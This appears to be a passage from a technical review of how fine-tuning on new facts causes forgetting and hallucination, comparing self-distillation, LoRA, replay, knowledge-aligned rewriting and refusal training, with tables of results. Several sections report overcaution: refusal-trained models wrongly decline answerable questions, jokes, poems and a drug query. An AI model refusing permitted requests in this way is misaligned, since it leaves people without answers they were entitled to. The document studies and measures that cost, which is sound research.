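This calculation covers only one question, but it suggests a problem that would not show up in top-answer accuracy. If a user sampled answers at a temperature of 1, the model would place Bergadena outside Greece about 40% of the time. The calculation also helps explain why a stronger penalty slowed learning in Kaplan and colleagues' tests. If λ is 1.5, the guaranteed minimum probability of the correct answer falls from 50% to 40% at τ = 1, so a confident teacher can keep a wrong answer ranked first.

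### How well it protects old facts

The table compares self-distillation with other methods, each at its best setting, on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Held-out accuracy peaked at about 93%.

| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty for moving parameters away from a saved copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
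| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Self-distillation reduced forgetting from about 15 percentage points to about 2, and the share of new facts the model learned was only 1.2 points lower. With self-distillation, the model still scored five points below the 95.8% it reached when trained only on known facts.

The alternatives restrict the parameters instead of the predictions. Weight decay shrinks parameters towards zero. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes most heavily in parameters that matter for old data. Kaplan and colleagues did not have the pre-training data, so they estimated which parameters mattered from a sample of known facts. A stronger version raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

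On 10,000 name-like towns, ordinary SFT caused about 10 points of forgetting. Self-distillation reduced this to about 3 points, even when the researchers applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position. Applying it to 76 random tokens did not reduce forgetting. The protection therefore depends on preserving the probabilities the teacher assigns to plausible answers, which include the answers to many other questions. This helps explain why limiting parameter changes was less effective.

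Self-distillation also limited drift in the internal representations of held-out places to the roughly 5% that came with learning the answer format. Kaplan and colleagues take this as evidence that it reduces interference. The calculation above suggests that self-distillation helps in a simpler way, by no longer raising the probability of each new answer once the model is moderately confident in it. A control run without a teacher could test this by ending training on each fact at about 60% confidence.

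The results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where held-out accuracy ended at about 95% with self-distillation and 85–86% with ordinary SFT. For facts that these models answered correctly only some of the time, self-distillation prevented roughly 90% of the forgetting. It did not help with WeaklyKnown facts in the small model, which answered about 13% of them correctly with self-distillation and 14% without.

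### Learning the task without the facts

Training only the attention layers suits developers who want a model to learn a style or format, but not the new facts in the training answers. When the small Qwen model was trained this way, it kept most of its old facts and learned only about 1% of the new ones.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried training smaller parts of the network. The more new facts a part could learn, the more old facts the model generally lost. Training one component of the feed-forward layers taught the model 8.6% of the new facts and left held-out accuracy at 91.8%, while training the other components taught it 24.2% and left accuracy at 88.3%. Freezing parameters therefore seems to protect old facts by preventing new learning, which makes it unsuitable when the developer wants the model to learn new facts.

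The evidence for larger models is less clear. Kaplan and colleagues write that training the whole attention block of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models did not prevent forgetting, and that only restricting training to one of the block's weight matrices did. But in their detailed results for the small model, training the whole block scored slightly higher than training any single matrix. A developer would have to test which works better on their own model.

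### A test on ordinary instructions

Most SFT data does not consist of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. They used a larger model to find facts in the examples and turn them into questions. They then tested which facts the small Qwen model already knew, and held out 229 that it knew well to measure forgetting.

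They trained for five epochs and measured response quality with AlpacaEval, in which another model compares each response with a reference answer. The first column gives the share of comparisons won after the fourth epoch, counting a tie as half a win.

| Training | Comparisons won | Known facts after five epochs | Drop from the highest score in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% | n/a |
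| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 points |

The researchers kept the same self-distillation settings as before, so they did not tune the method to this dataset. But ordinary SFT and self-distillation differ by only 13 of the 229 facts. The AlpacaEval results cover 200 instructions, and repeated tests of the base model alone varied by two points, so self-distillation's 1.8-point lead may be noise.

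Ordinary SFT also produced the highest factual score of any run, 86.9% after its third epoch, but the score fell to 80.3% in the next epoch. A developer who tested known facts throughout training could have avoided the loss by stopping after the third epoch. In this test, self-distillation's main advantage is that the result depends less on when training stops.

### Mixing old facts back in

Replay is an older remedy for forgetting that mixes earlier training material with the new. It only partly worked in Zucchet and colleagues' small network.

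Kaplan and colleagues' ordinary SFT run suggests that replay protects the repeated facts far better than it protects others. Half of the run's training examples were facts the model already knew, so it included a form of replay. After training, the model had 99% accuracy on those facts but only 78% on similar known facts outside the training set. This would limit how much replay can protect, because a developer cannot list everything a model knows and usually has no access to the pre-training data that would make broader replay possible.

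Pletenev and colleagues got mixed results when they added known facts to the training data for their LoRA adapters. They sorted the test questions into categories much like SliCK's and counted how many moved to a better or worse one.

With ten new facts, adding one known fact for each new one reduced the share of questions that moved to a worse category from 24.5% to 18.1%. But the number that fell from always correct to never correct rose from 409 to 709. The known facts seem to have made losses less common but some of them more severe.

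The order of the training data may matter as much as the mixture, since Dang and colleagues' KnownPatch worked better when the known facts came last. None of these tests combined replay with self-distillation.

### How many facts can an adapter take?

Pletenev and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, on the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It learned 500 new facts almost perfectly and 98% of 3,000 within ten epochs. Kaplan and colleagues taught larger adapters about 95% of 8,000 facts.

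Storage space was probably not the limit in either study. A rank-1 adapter on those layers has about 1.8 million parameters. At the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li estimated for well-trained networks, it could hold over 1,000 bits for each of the 3,000 facts, and a short answer needs far less. An adapter may store facts less efficiently than a network trained from scratch, but the margin is large.

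The damage to other answers is a tighter limit. The table shows the results when Pletenev and colleagues trained on 3,000 new facts with different kinds of added examples. Questions about the new facts made up 14% of the test.

| Added for each new fact | New facts learned | Questions that improved | Questions that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 22.2% | 23.5% |
| One known fact | 92% | 22.9% | 20.2% |
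| Ten known facts | 48% | 16.3% | 14.9% |
| Ten rewordings of the question | 99% | 21.3% | 25.3% |

Without added examples, the trained facts account for about 14 of the 22.2 points of improvement. On the other questions, answers that improved therefore account for about 8 points, and answers that got worse account for more than 20.

Training on ten known facts per new fact reduced the damage, but the model learned only about half of the new facts. Longer training might have taught it the rest, perhaps with more damage. Training on ten rewordings of each new fact made learning faster but did slightly more damage elsewhere. The researchers tested the new facts with their original questions, so the experiment could not show whether rewording made the facts easier to use, which was its main benefit in Allen-Zhu and Li's work.

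Adding ten known facts or rewordings for each new fact also lowered accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The best mixture for protecting one set of facts may therefore harm other abilities, so developers should test both.

### Retention is not restraint

Kaplan and colleagues' held-out test does not measure how self-distillation affects guessing about unfamiliar subjects, and the effect could go in either direction. The teacher has just been trained for an epoch on direct answers, with no examples of abstention, so staying close to it would not teach the model to decline. But if the teacher spreads its probability over many countries when asked about an unfamiliar town, staying close to it might keep the model from becoming overconfident. Comparing the model's confidence on invented towns outside the training set, with and without self-distillation, would help settle the question.

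Liu and colleagues used an extended version of Prereq-Tune to test whether a model could learn to decline questions it cannot answer. They left some invented facts out of the first adapter and used "I don't know" as the answer to questions about them, so the model was certain not to know those facts. The finished model declined 85.6% of the real questions it could not answer, compared with 85.3% for a model trained on real questions with similar labels. It also wrongly declined 33.6% of the questions whose answers it knew, compared with 35.5% for the other model.

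## Does it help to train only on what the model already knows?

Self-distillation and Prereq-Tune both start from training answers that contain new facts and try to limit the harm. A developer can instead remove the new facts before fine-tuning, so that the answers contain only claims the base model already knows. Becker and colleagues call this knowledge-aligned SFT. Training on a written answer teaches a model how to respond, including how long and detailed to be, but also trains it to state particular facts. If the model already knows those facts, it can learn the style without learning to guess.

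To train only on what the model already knows, a developer can have the base model write the answers, or take human answers and remove the claims the model seems not to know.

### Letting the base model write the answers

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first tested whether more accurate training answers make a model more accurate. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on biographies of 500 people that the base model had written, from memory in one run and with retrieved documents in the other. They then used FActScore to check the fine-tuned models' biographies of 183 test people.

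| Source of the test biographies | Share of claims true | True claims each | False claims each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Model fine-tuned on biographies written from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Model fine-tuned on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |

The documents made the training biographies much more accurate, but the model trained on those biographies was slightly less accurate than the other fine-tuned model. It stated as many true facts but about two more false ones per biography. One would expect this if it had learned to write at a level of detail that it could support only with documents.

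A difference of two points on 183 people is weak evidence by itself. The effect was much larger with preference training (DPO). When the favoured biographies came from documents and the rejected ones from memory, only 23.5% of the model's claims were true, and it made 34.9 false claims per biography. The two biographies in each pair differ largely in the facts that the documents supplied, so DPO trains the model mainly on facts it doesn't know. DPO also pushes the model away from what it recalls, which SFT doesn't do, so we can't infer much about SFT from the size of this drop.

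Lin and colleagues used this result to build a method, also called FLAME, that first sorts instructions by whether they call for facts. For each factual instruction, the base model writes ten training answers, guided by five human answers to similar instructions. For the rest, such as requests for a story, the method keeps the human answers as training data.

In a test on Llama 2 70B with 3,200 instructions from OpenAssistant, FLAME produced 19.5 false claims per biography, compared with 26.8 for SFT on human answers, while true claims fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. A judge model rated its general responses about as good. But on a separate set of 141 knowledge-heavy instructions, the share of true claims hardly changed (54.2%, compared with 54.4% for ordinary SFT).

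FLAME avoids teaching new facts, but the base model's answers can be wrong, so FLAME may train a model to repeat its own mistakes.

Meta's procedure for Llama 3 replaces such mistakes with refusals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the principle that post-training should align the model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Meta generated training data as follows:

1. Take a passage from the pre-training data and have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
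2. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
3. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as a reference, and whether it is informative.
4. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to train on.

Because the passages come from the pre-training data, the model has had a chance to learn every fact in question. Meta describes the procedure but does not report its effect separately.

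### Cutting the unfamiliar claims

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for three epochs on LFRQA, a set of long, human-written answers full of niche facts. When they used all of LFRQA instead of 10% of it, the share of true claims in the model's biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%. The share fell from 82.2% to 73.8% on WildHalu, which asks for descriptions of real people, places and things, many without a Wikipedia page.

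More data also means more training updates, so this drop alone doesn't show that unfamiliar facts caused it. Wu and colleagues therefore made a second version of the data. They removed the quarter of claims that the base model was least certain about and had GPT-4o combine the rest into new answers. Adding more of this data made the model more truthful.

Training on the filtered answers also made the model less helpful, according to a GPT-4o judge told to ignore accuracy. The reported p-value for both effects is 0.000015, or 1 in 2¹⁶. A one-sided test on 16 pairs gives this value only when all 16 differ in the same direction, so the trade-off seems to have appeared in every comparison. The p-value doesn't measure how large the trade-off was. Cutting claims also shortens the training answers, so some of the gain may have come from brevity.

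To avoid the loss of helpfulness, Wu and colleagues proposed UNIT, which leaves the answer whole and adds a list of its uncertain claims at the end. The answers were about as helpful and truthful as after ordinary SFT. But the lists were poor at picking out false claims. Their average accuracy on true and false claims was 50–55%, and chance would give 50%.

### Rewriting answers around what the model recalls

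Becker and colleagues compared FLAME, Wu and colleagues' filter, and two methods of their own under the same conditions. They started every model from Qwen3-4B-Base and trained it for five epochs on the OpenAssistant prompts.

One of the new methods, Evidence Rewrite, repairs FLAME by keeping only the claims in the base model's answers that Wikipedia supports. The other, Recall Rewrite, starts from the human answer and uses the repeated-question test to find the claims that the base model can't reliably recall. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, then rewrites the answer without those claims, preserving its structure and style. If too little remains to answer the prompt, the training answer becomes "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information".

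The method removes true claims that the base model can't recall. One human answer put dark matter at about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model gave 27% in all ten attempts (which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined), so the rewriter deleted the correct figure and left the rest of the answer alone. The median rewritten answer kept 97% of its characters, and 302 of the 3,467 answers became refusals. The whole rewrite cost about $44.

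The table shows the results for biographies of 500 people, and its last column shows the share of true claims on WildHalu. The counts of false claims are approximate and are calculated from the two published figures beside them.

| Training | Biographies declined | True claims | False claims | Share true | Share true, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
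| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| Uncertainty filter (Wu and colleagues) | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

FLAME failed to beat ordinary SFT here, although it had helped Llama 2 70B on prompts from the same collection. A four-billion-parameter model knows less, so more of the training answers it writes are false. A version of Evidence Rewrite that adds little more than fact-checking and rewriting to FLAME reached 37.8% on biographies and 79.2% on WildHalu, which suggests that false training answers were at least part of the problem. FLAME also had less to gain because the base model already knew 79% of the factual claims in the human answers, so FLAME replaced mostly familiar text with answers that included the model's own errors.

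The uncertainty filter removed about a third of the false claims and almost none of the true ones. Recall Rewrite removed over three-quarters of the false claims, but also half of the true ones.

Roughly 12 points of Recall Rewrite's 20-point gain in the table came from declining to write about difficult people, and the other eight came from writing more accurate biographies. For the 248 people whom both its model and the ordinary SFT model described, 56% of the Recall Rewrite model's claims were true, compared with about 49% for ordinary SFT.

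When the Recall Rewrite model declined to describe a person, the ordinary model's description was usually mostly false. In 224 of the 252 cases, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims about the person were true. For example, when asked about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, the ordinary model described a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show, and the Recall Rewrite model declined.

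The results on OLMo 3 7B were similar but weaker. Recall Rewrite raised the share of true claims from 37.3% to 47.3% in biographies and from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu, and the model declined to write 120 biographies instead of three. OLMo's own developers used SFT, preference training and RL, and their model reached 51.8% in biographies. It also stated more true facts than the Recall Rewrite model but did worse on WildHalu (78.5%). Becker and colleagues did not test whether the two approaches work better together.

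### Changing only the share of known claims

Recall Rewrite's training set also contained 302 refusals that the ordinary set lacked, so the main comparison doesn't show that familiar claims caused its gains. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on Qwen 3 4B. Every run used the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary answers and the same 302 refusals. The runs differed only in the factual claims in the ordinary answers, of which the base model already knew all, half, or none.

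| Known share of factual claims | Claims per training answer | Biographies declined (of 500) | True claims | Share true | Share true, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

The number of biographies each model declined to write is the most informative result. All three models were trained on the same 302 examples of declining, but only the one trained on known claims declined many biographies. Its training data followed a fairly consistent rule: answer with facts the model had, and decline when it had too few. In the other runs, the training data also included confident answers full of facts the model lacked, so unfamiliarity was no longer a reason to decline.

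This is evidence about guessing rather than forgetting, because most of the test people were probably unfamiliar to the base model, judging by how often the ordinary SFT model was wrong about them. Interference could make a model give wrong answers about people it used to know, but it doesn't explain why a model would stop declining to describe unfamiliar people. The result agrees with Kang and colleagues' TriviaQA test, where it mattered more which questions had "I don't know" labels than how many did.

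The results were similar on UnknownBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. The model trained only on known claims had the best balance between declining unanswerable questions and answering the others. The models trained with unknown claims declined less reliably on two of the three question sets.

Becker and colleagues did not control the number of claims per training answer. Unknown claims were scarcer, so the number fell from 16.5 to 12.6 as the known share fell. Shorter training answers should normally make a model more cautious about detail, so length probably doesn't explain why the models trained on them guessed more. But removing every familiar fact from an answer may leave it disjointed or barely relevant to the question. Cutting all three sets to the same number of claims would help rule this out. The test also covers only one model and one dataset.

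The runs with 50% and 0% known claims gave nearly the same results, so making half the claims unknown was enough to cause most of the harm. By the same measure, only about 21% of the claims in OpenAssistant's human answers were unknown, so a run at that level would be more useful to a developer deciding whether to rewrite an ordinary dataset.

Training on known claims was not enough by itself either. In other runs, Becker and colleagues kept the usual Recall Rewrite filter but cut the refusals in the training data from 302 to 100. The model then declined 66 biographies instead of 252, and its share of true claims fell to 43.9%. This was slightly below the 45.1% reached with the uncertainty filter, which also yielded far more true claims. Recall Rewrite's lead on biographies therefore depends heavily on its refusal examples.

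### How much the caution costs

Becker and colleagues also report FActScore, which they calculate as the average share of true claims per response. They count every refusal as 100% true, so a model that declined all 500 requests would score 100. On biographies, Recall Rewrite scores 76.4 and ordinary SFT scores 34.1. Recall Rewrite's 252 refusals contribute 50.4 of its 76.4 points, and the biographies it did write average about 52.

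UnknownBench shows more directly how often models wrongly decline answerable questions, because half of its questions have answers. The other half rest on a false premise, concern an invented concept, or are real questions with a noun replaced by an invented one. Becker and colleagues report precision and recall, from which one can calculate this rate for each model.

| Question set | Unanswerable questions declined, ordinary SFT | Unanswerable questions declined, Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions declined, ordinary SFT | Answerable questions declined, Recall Rewrite |
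|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Invented nouns in real questions | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

On all three sets, Recall Rewrite had the best combined score (F1) of the methods compared, but wrong refusals roughly doubled. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what people ask. If nine in ten questions were answerable and resembled those in the last row, the ordinary model would answer or decline appropriately 73% of the time, and the Recall Rewrite model only 55%.

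Part of this drawback comes from mistakes in the rewriting, which a developer could fix. GPT-5 mini turned seven answers into refusals even though none of their claims had failed the test, and another 114 even though at most a quarter of their factual claims had failed. Many of these answers contained code. The fine-tuned model also declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing that hardly depend on stored facts.

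Training only on what the model already knows has other inherent drawbacks. When asked about Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, the ordinary model made 21 true claims, while the Recall Rewrite model declined to answer. A strict test of recall also discards facts the model knows only some of the time, which were the most useful training examples in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

### Lowering confidence in doubtful words

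*PRISM* describes a method that keeps the doubtful claims in the training answers but discourages the model from becoming too sure of them. A preprocessing step marks the words that state facts and gives each sentence a risk score between 0 and 1. If a sentence depends on a riskier earlier one, it takes on the higher score. The training loss is

loss = next-token loss + λ × average of [−r log(1 − p)]

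The average is over the tokens that carry facts, p is the probability the model gives to the written token, and r is the risk score. The penalty grows as p approaches 1, while the ordinary loss keeps falling.

The penalty applies only if the written token is the model's first choice and would remain so after a hypothetical cut to its probability. The method multiplies that probability by 1 − r, where r is the sentence's risk, and shares the rest among the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. In an invented example, "geneticist" has a probability of 90%, "chemist" has 5%, and the risk is 0.5. The cut would lower "geneticist" to 45% and raise "chemist" to 27.5%, so the penalty applies. If "chemist" had started at 9%, it would have risen to 49.5% and overtaken "geneticist", so the penalty would not apply. A sentence with the maximum risk of 1 never gets a penalty, because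 the cut would reduce the written token's probability to zero.

The risk score describes the sentence, not what a particular base model knows, so this method is only loosely a form of knowledge alignment. The experiments also included NOVA, which is closer to knowledge alignment because it drops whole training examples when the base model's sampled answers suggest that it is unfamiliar with them. The table gives the average score on three factual tests.

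| Base model | Ordinary SFT | NOVA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 74.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 73.0 | 74.9 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 67.2 | 72.9 |

PRISM improved on ordinary SFT in all three models, by 0.5 to 2.8 points, though the smallest gain may be noise. On Qwen 3 4B, the average showed no clear trend as λ increased: it was 73.7, 74.5, 73.8 and 74.1 at λ values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. NOVA's 4-point loss on Llama suggests that discarding whole examples can remove useful training along with the unfamiliar facts.

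All three factual tests supply reference text, so a fair comparison with Recall Rewrite would need a test in which the model answers from memory, such as Becker and colleagues' biographies. Such a test would also measure how many true claims each method preserves.

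## Can a model be trained to say it does not know?

Knowledge-aligned SFT takes unfamiliar facts out of the training answers. A developer can also keep the unfamiliar questions and change their answers to admit ignorance, which is called refusal-aware fine-tuning. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, describe a widely adopted version with two steps:

1. The base model answers every training question once. Questions it gets right form a "certain" set, and the rest form an "uncertain" set.
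2. The developers rewrite the training answers to reflect this split, then run ordinary SFT.

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to rewrite the training answers. Replacement swaps the answer to each uncertain question for a phrase such as "I don't know". Padding, their main method, keeps the correct answer and adds a question about whether the model is sure of it, followed by "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones.

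Unlike replacement, which removes the new fact altogether, padding still trains the model to call Ron Konopka a geneticist, so it can cause the same damage as training on any other new fact. Its labels can also become out of date, because a model that has learned the fact should no longer be unsure. Zhang and colleagues trained for only one epoch, which probably limited both problems.

Lucky guesses also put unfamiliar questions in the certain set. In the birthplace example, a model that answers "London" for all 100 unfamiliar people is right about 40 of them, and those 40 go into the certain set. With padding, the training answers for those 40 are followed by "I am sure", and the other 60 by "I am unsure". The model could learn to say "I am sure" whenever it guesses "London". With replacement, it would learn to answer "London" 40% of the time and to decline 60% of the time. If it always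 gave its most likely reply, it would decline all 100 questions.

Asking a question several times makes lucky guesses easier to detect. In a variant of R-Tuning, the base model answers each question ten times, and the developers use entropy to measure how much its answers vary. They label the half of the questions with the most varied answers "I am unsure". This variant was generally better than the original at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But it labels half the questions unsure however much the model knows, and it treats a wrong answer as certain if the model gives it every time.

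### What the refusals cost

Gekhman and colleagues took their training set in which half the examples were Unknown, changed the answer to each of those to "I don't know", and left the known examples alone. They report the share of test questions the model answered and its accuracy on those. Multiplying the two gives the share of all test questions it answered correctly.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on answered questions |
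|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | 43.0% |
| Relabelled, early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% | 61.8% |
| Ordinary, 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% | 38.8% |
| Relabelled, 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% | 61.8% |

At early stopping, the relabelled model's accuracy on the questions it answers is almost 19 points higher, but the share of all questions it answers correctly is 6.7 points lower. On the test set of 10,481 questions, it gives about 700 fewer correct answers and 3,600 fewer wrong ones. Most users would probably accept losing one correct answer to avoid about five wrong ones, but they need to see both numbers to judge.

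Accuracy on answered questions stays at 61.8% from early stopping to the fiftieth epoch, but correct answers fall from 36.3% to 34.4% of all questions. Wrong answers fall too, so the extra training seems mainly to have made the model decline more often. Ordinary training instead turned correct answers into wrong ones over the same period.

Relabelling should help whether the damage from new facts comes from guessing or from interference. It stops rewarding the model for answers it has no basis for, and it also removes the new facts that could interfere with old ones. The improvement therefore doesn't show which of the two causes the damage.

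### Whose ignorance the labels describe

Kang and colleagues' run with randomly placed labels showed that "I don't know" labels have to match gaps in the model's own knowledge, so reusing one model's refusal data for another is risky. In Calderon and colleagues' test, the Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters had stored 15% of their Wikipedia facts, and the one with 27 billion had stored 77%. If a developer trained the larger model to decline every question whose answer the smaller one had not stored, at least 62 of every 100 examples would teach the larger model to withhold a fact it had stored. Some of those refusals would still be reasonable, because the larger model could not have recalled all of those facts. If the developer instead used the larger model's labels to train the smaller one, at least 62 of every 100 examples would teach the smaller model to state a fact it had not stored.

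Giving a model documents to consult also changes which questions it should decline. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adapts R-Tuning to models that search for documents before answering, and it bases the refusal labels on what the model can answer with those documents. If a developer instead took the labels from tests without documents, the model would learn to decline questions that its documents answer.

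Later fine-tuning can undo a model's training to abstain. *SEAT* (2025) describes models that admitted ignorance about unfamiliar subjects until developers fine-tuned them on new facts about other subjects. The models then gave confident, invented answers. The paper's analysis suggests that the fine-tuning displaced the internal representations associated with abstaining, so the models no longer abstained on unfamiliar questions. Pletenev and colleagues' model, which stopped abstaining after learning ten facts, may have changed in the same way. A developer who wants a model to learn new facts and still abstain should therefore test for both after the last stage of training.

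### Do refusals carry over to new subjects?

Zhang and colleagues trained on half the subject areas in each of two datasets, ParaRel (factual questions) and MMLU, and tested on the other half. They scored the results by average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are mostly right. The table gives these scores.

| Base model | ParaRel, R-Tuning | ParaRel, ordinary SFT | MMLU, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary SFT |
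|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 69.4 | 68.4 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 74.6 | 78.1 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA 13B | 77.3 | 64.1 | 77.4 | 67.4 |

R-Tuning did better than ordinary SFT in four of the six comparisons on subject areas not used in training, and in all six on the areas that were. The large gain for the 13-billion-parameter model on ParaRel comes mostly from a poor baseline, since ordinary SFT scored 14 points lower on that model than on the smaller LLaMA. When the researchers trained on five datasets together, R-Tuning also did better on a sixth that the models had not seen. They concluded that declining to answer is a general skill that a model can learn from one task and use on others.

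However, *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, cites findings that this kind of fine-tuning generalises poorly across subjects and models. Average precision also measures only how well a model ranks its answers by confidence. It doesn't show whether the model starts declining to answer at a sensible level of confidence, which is what a user would notice on a new subject.

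### Refusing too much

Unnecessary refusals can be roughly estimated from Gekhman and colleagues' figures. Their base model could not answer 33% of the test questions even occasionally (the Unknown group). The relabelled model declined 41.3% at early stopping, so at least 8% of all test questions were ones it declined but the base model could sometimes answer. The share is higher if the relabelled model tried to answer some Unknown questions. Many of the unnecessary refusals probably concerned facts that the base model seldom got right, so few correct answers were lost.

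A tester needs a record of the original model's answers to measure unnecessary refusals directly. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) divides test questions into those the original model answered correctly and those it got wrong. It then measures how much accuracy the new model keeps on the first group and how often it declines to answer the second. A model that declined every question would score perfectly on the second group but zero on the first.

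How a developer updates the parameters may also matter. *Know Your Limits* reports that models declined to answer too often and lost general abilities when all their parameters were fine-tuned, while LoRA reduced both problems and improved abstention. LoRA limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour, which may stop a few hundred refusals in the training data from affecting every answer.

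Part of the problem comes from treating each training example as either known or unknown. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) instead sample the base model several times to score how well it knows each answer, so a fact it recalls half the time can count as partly known. They scale the training signal by that score and also encourage explicit "I don't know" replies.

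Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) proposed selective abstention learning (SEAL) in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*. SEAL lets a model abstain within an answer. According to *PRISM*, it adds a rejection token to the model's vocabulary. When a training answer contains something the model doesn't know, the model can put probability on this token instead of learning to state the fact. An extra term in the loss discourages this when the model could predict the correct token.

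When the finished model writes, SEAL checks the probability of the rejection token at each step and penalises continuations where it is high. In a biography, this could steer the model away from a doubtful birthplace without making it decline the whole request. That would avoid a drawback of Recall Rewrite, whose refusals discarded the true claims about a person along with the false ones. But the penalty does not guarantee a true alternative, since the model may switch to another false claim with a low rejection probability.

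A developer could hide a model's least confident answers instead of training it to decline. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tests this on instruction-tuned models, using only answers with confidence of at least 95%. Hiding the least confident fifth of these raised the accuracy of a Mistral model from 74.6% to 77.5%, and of a Qwen model from 73.8% to 78.9%. For the Mistral model, this hid correct answers to about 12.6% of all the questions and wrong answers to 7.4%. The test is hard on the method because the answers differ so little in confidence, but users are also least likely to question errors made with such high confidence.

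### Grading that rewards guessing

The way developers grade models can also encourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, so developers who choose models by their scores favor models that guess.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* begins with pre-training, where errors arise even if every training document is true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has not learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the analysis predicts that the base model will give false answers for at least a fifth of birthdays. The result holds even when the training text includes admissions of ignorance. It applies to models whose probabilities match the text they were trained on, and later training can change those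 probabilities. The paper therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

Ordinary grading gives a model no reason to say it does not know. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any answer that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" could score below a helpful reply that contains false claims.

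To change this incentive, a grader can subtract L points for each wrong answer and keep abstentions at 0. If p is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score is

p − L(1 − p)

This is above 0 when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the grader sets L/(1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence needed to answer (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (L) |
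|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1.5 when a correct answer earns 1, which gives the 60% threshold in their experiments.

By the same formula, Gekhman and colleagues' relabelled model scores higher at early stopping than the ordinary one if the penalty L is above 6.7/34.6, or about 0.19. That corresponds to a confidence threshold of only 16%. But at a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a threshold of 75%, the relabelled model scores −31 per 100 questions and would do better to decline them all, because only 61.8% of its answers are right.

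Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can adjust how often it answers. The same model could then guess freely in a quiz and hold back on a medical question. A fixed set of "I don't know" labels instead trains it to decline at roughly one level of confidence.

### What developers' models do

In the peer-reviewed paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini, but it ranks higher if only accuracy is measured.

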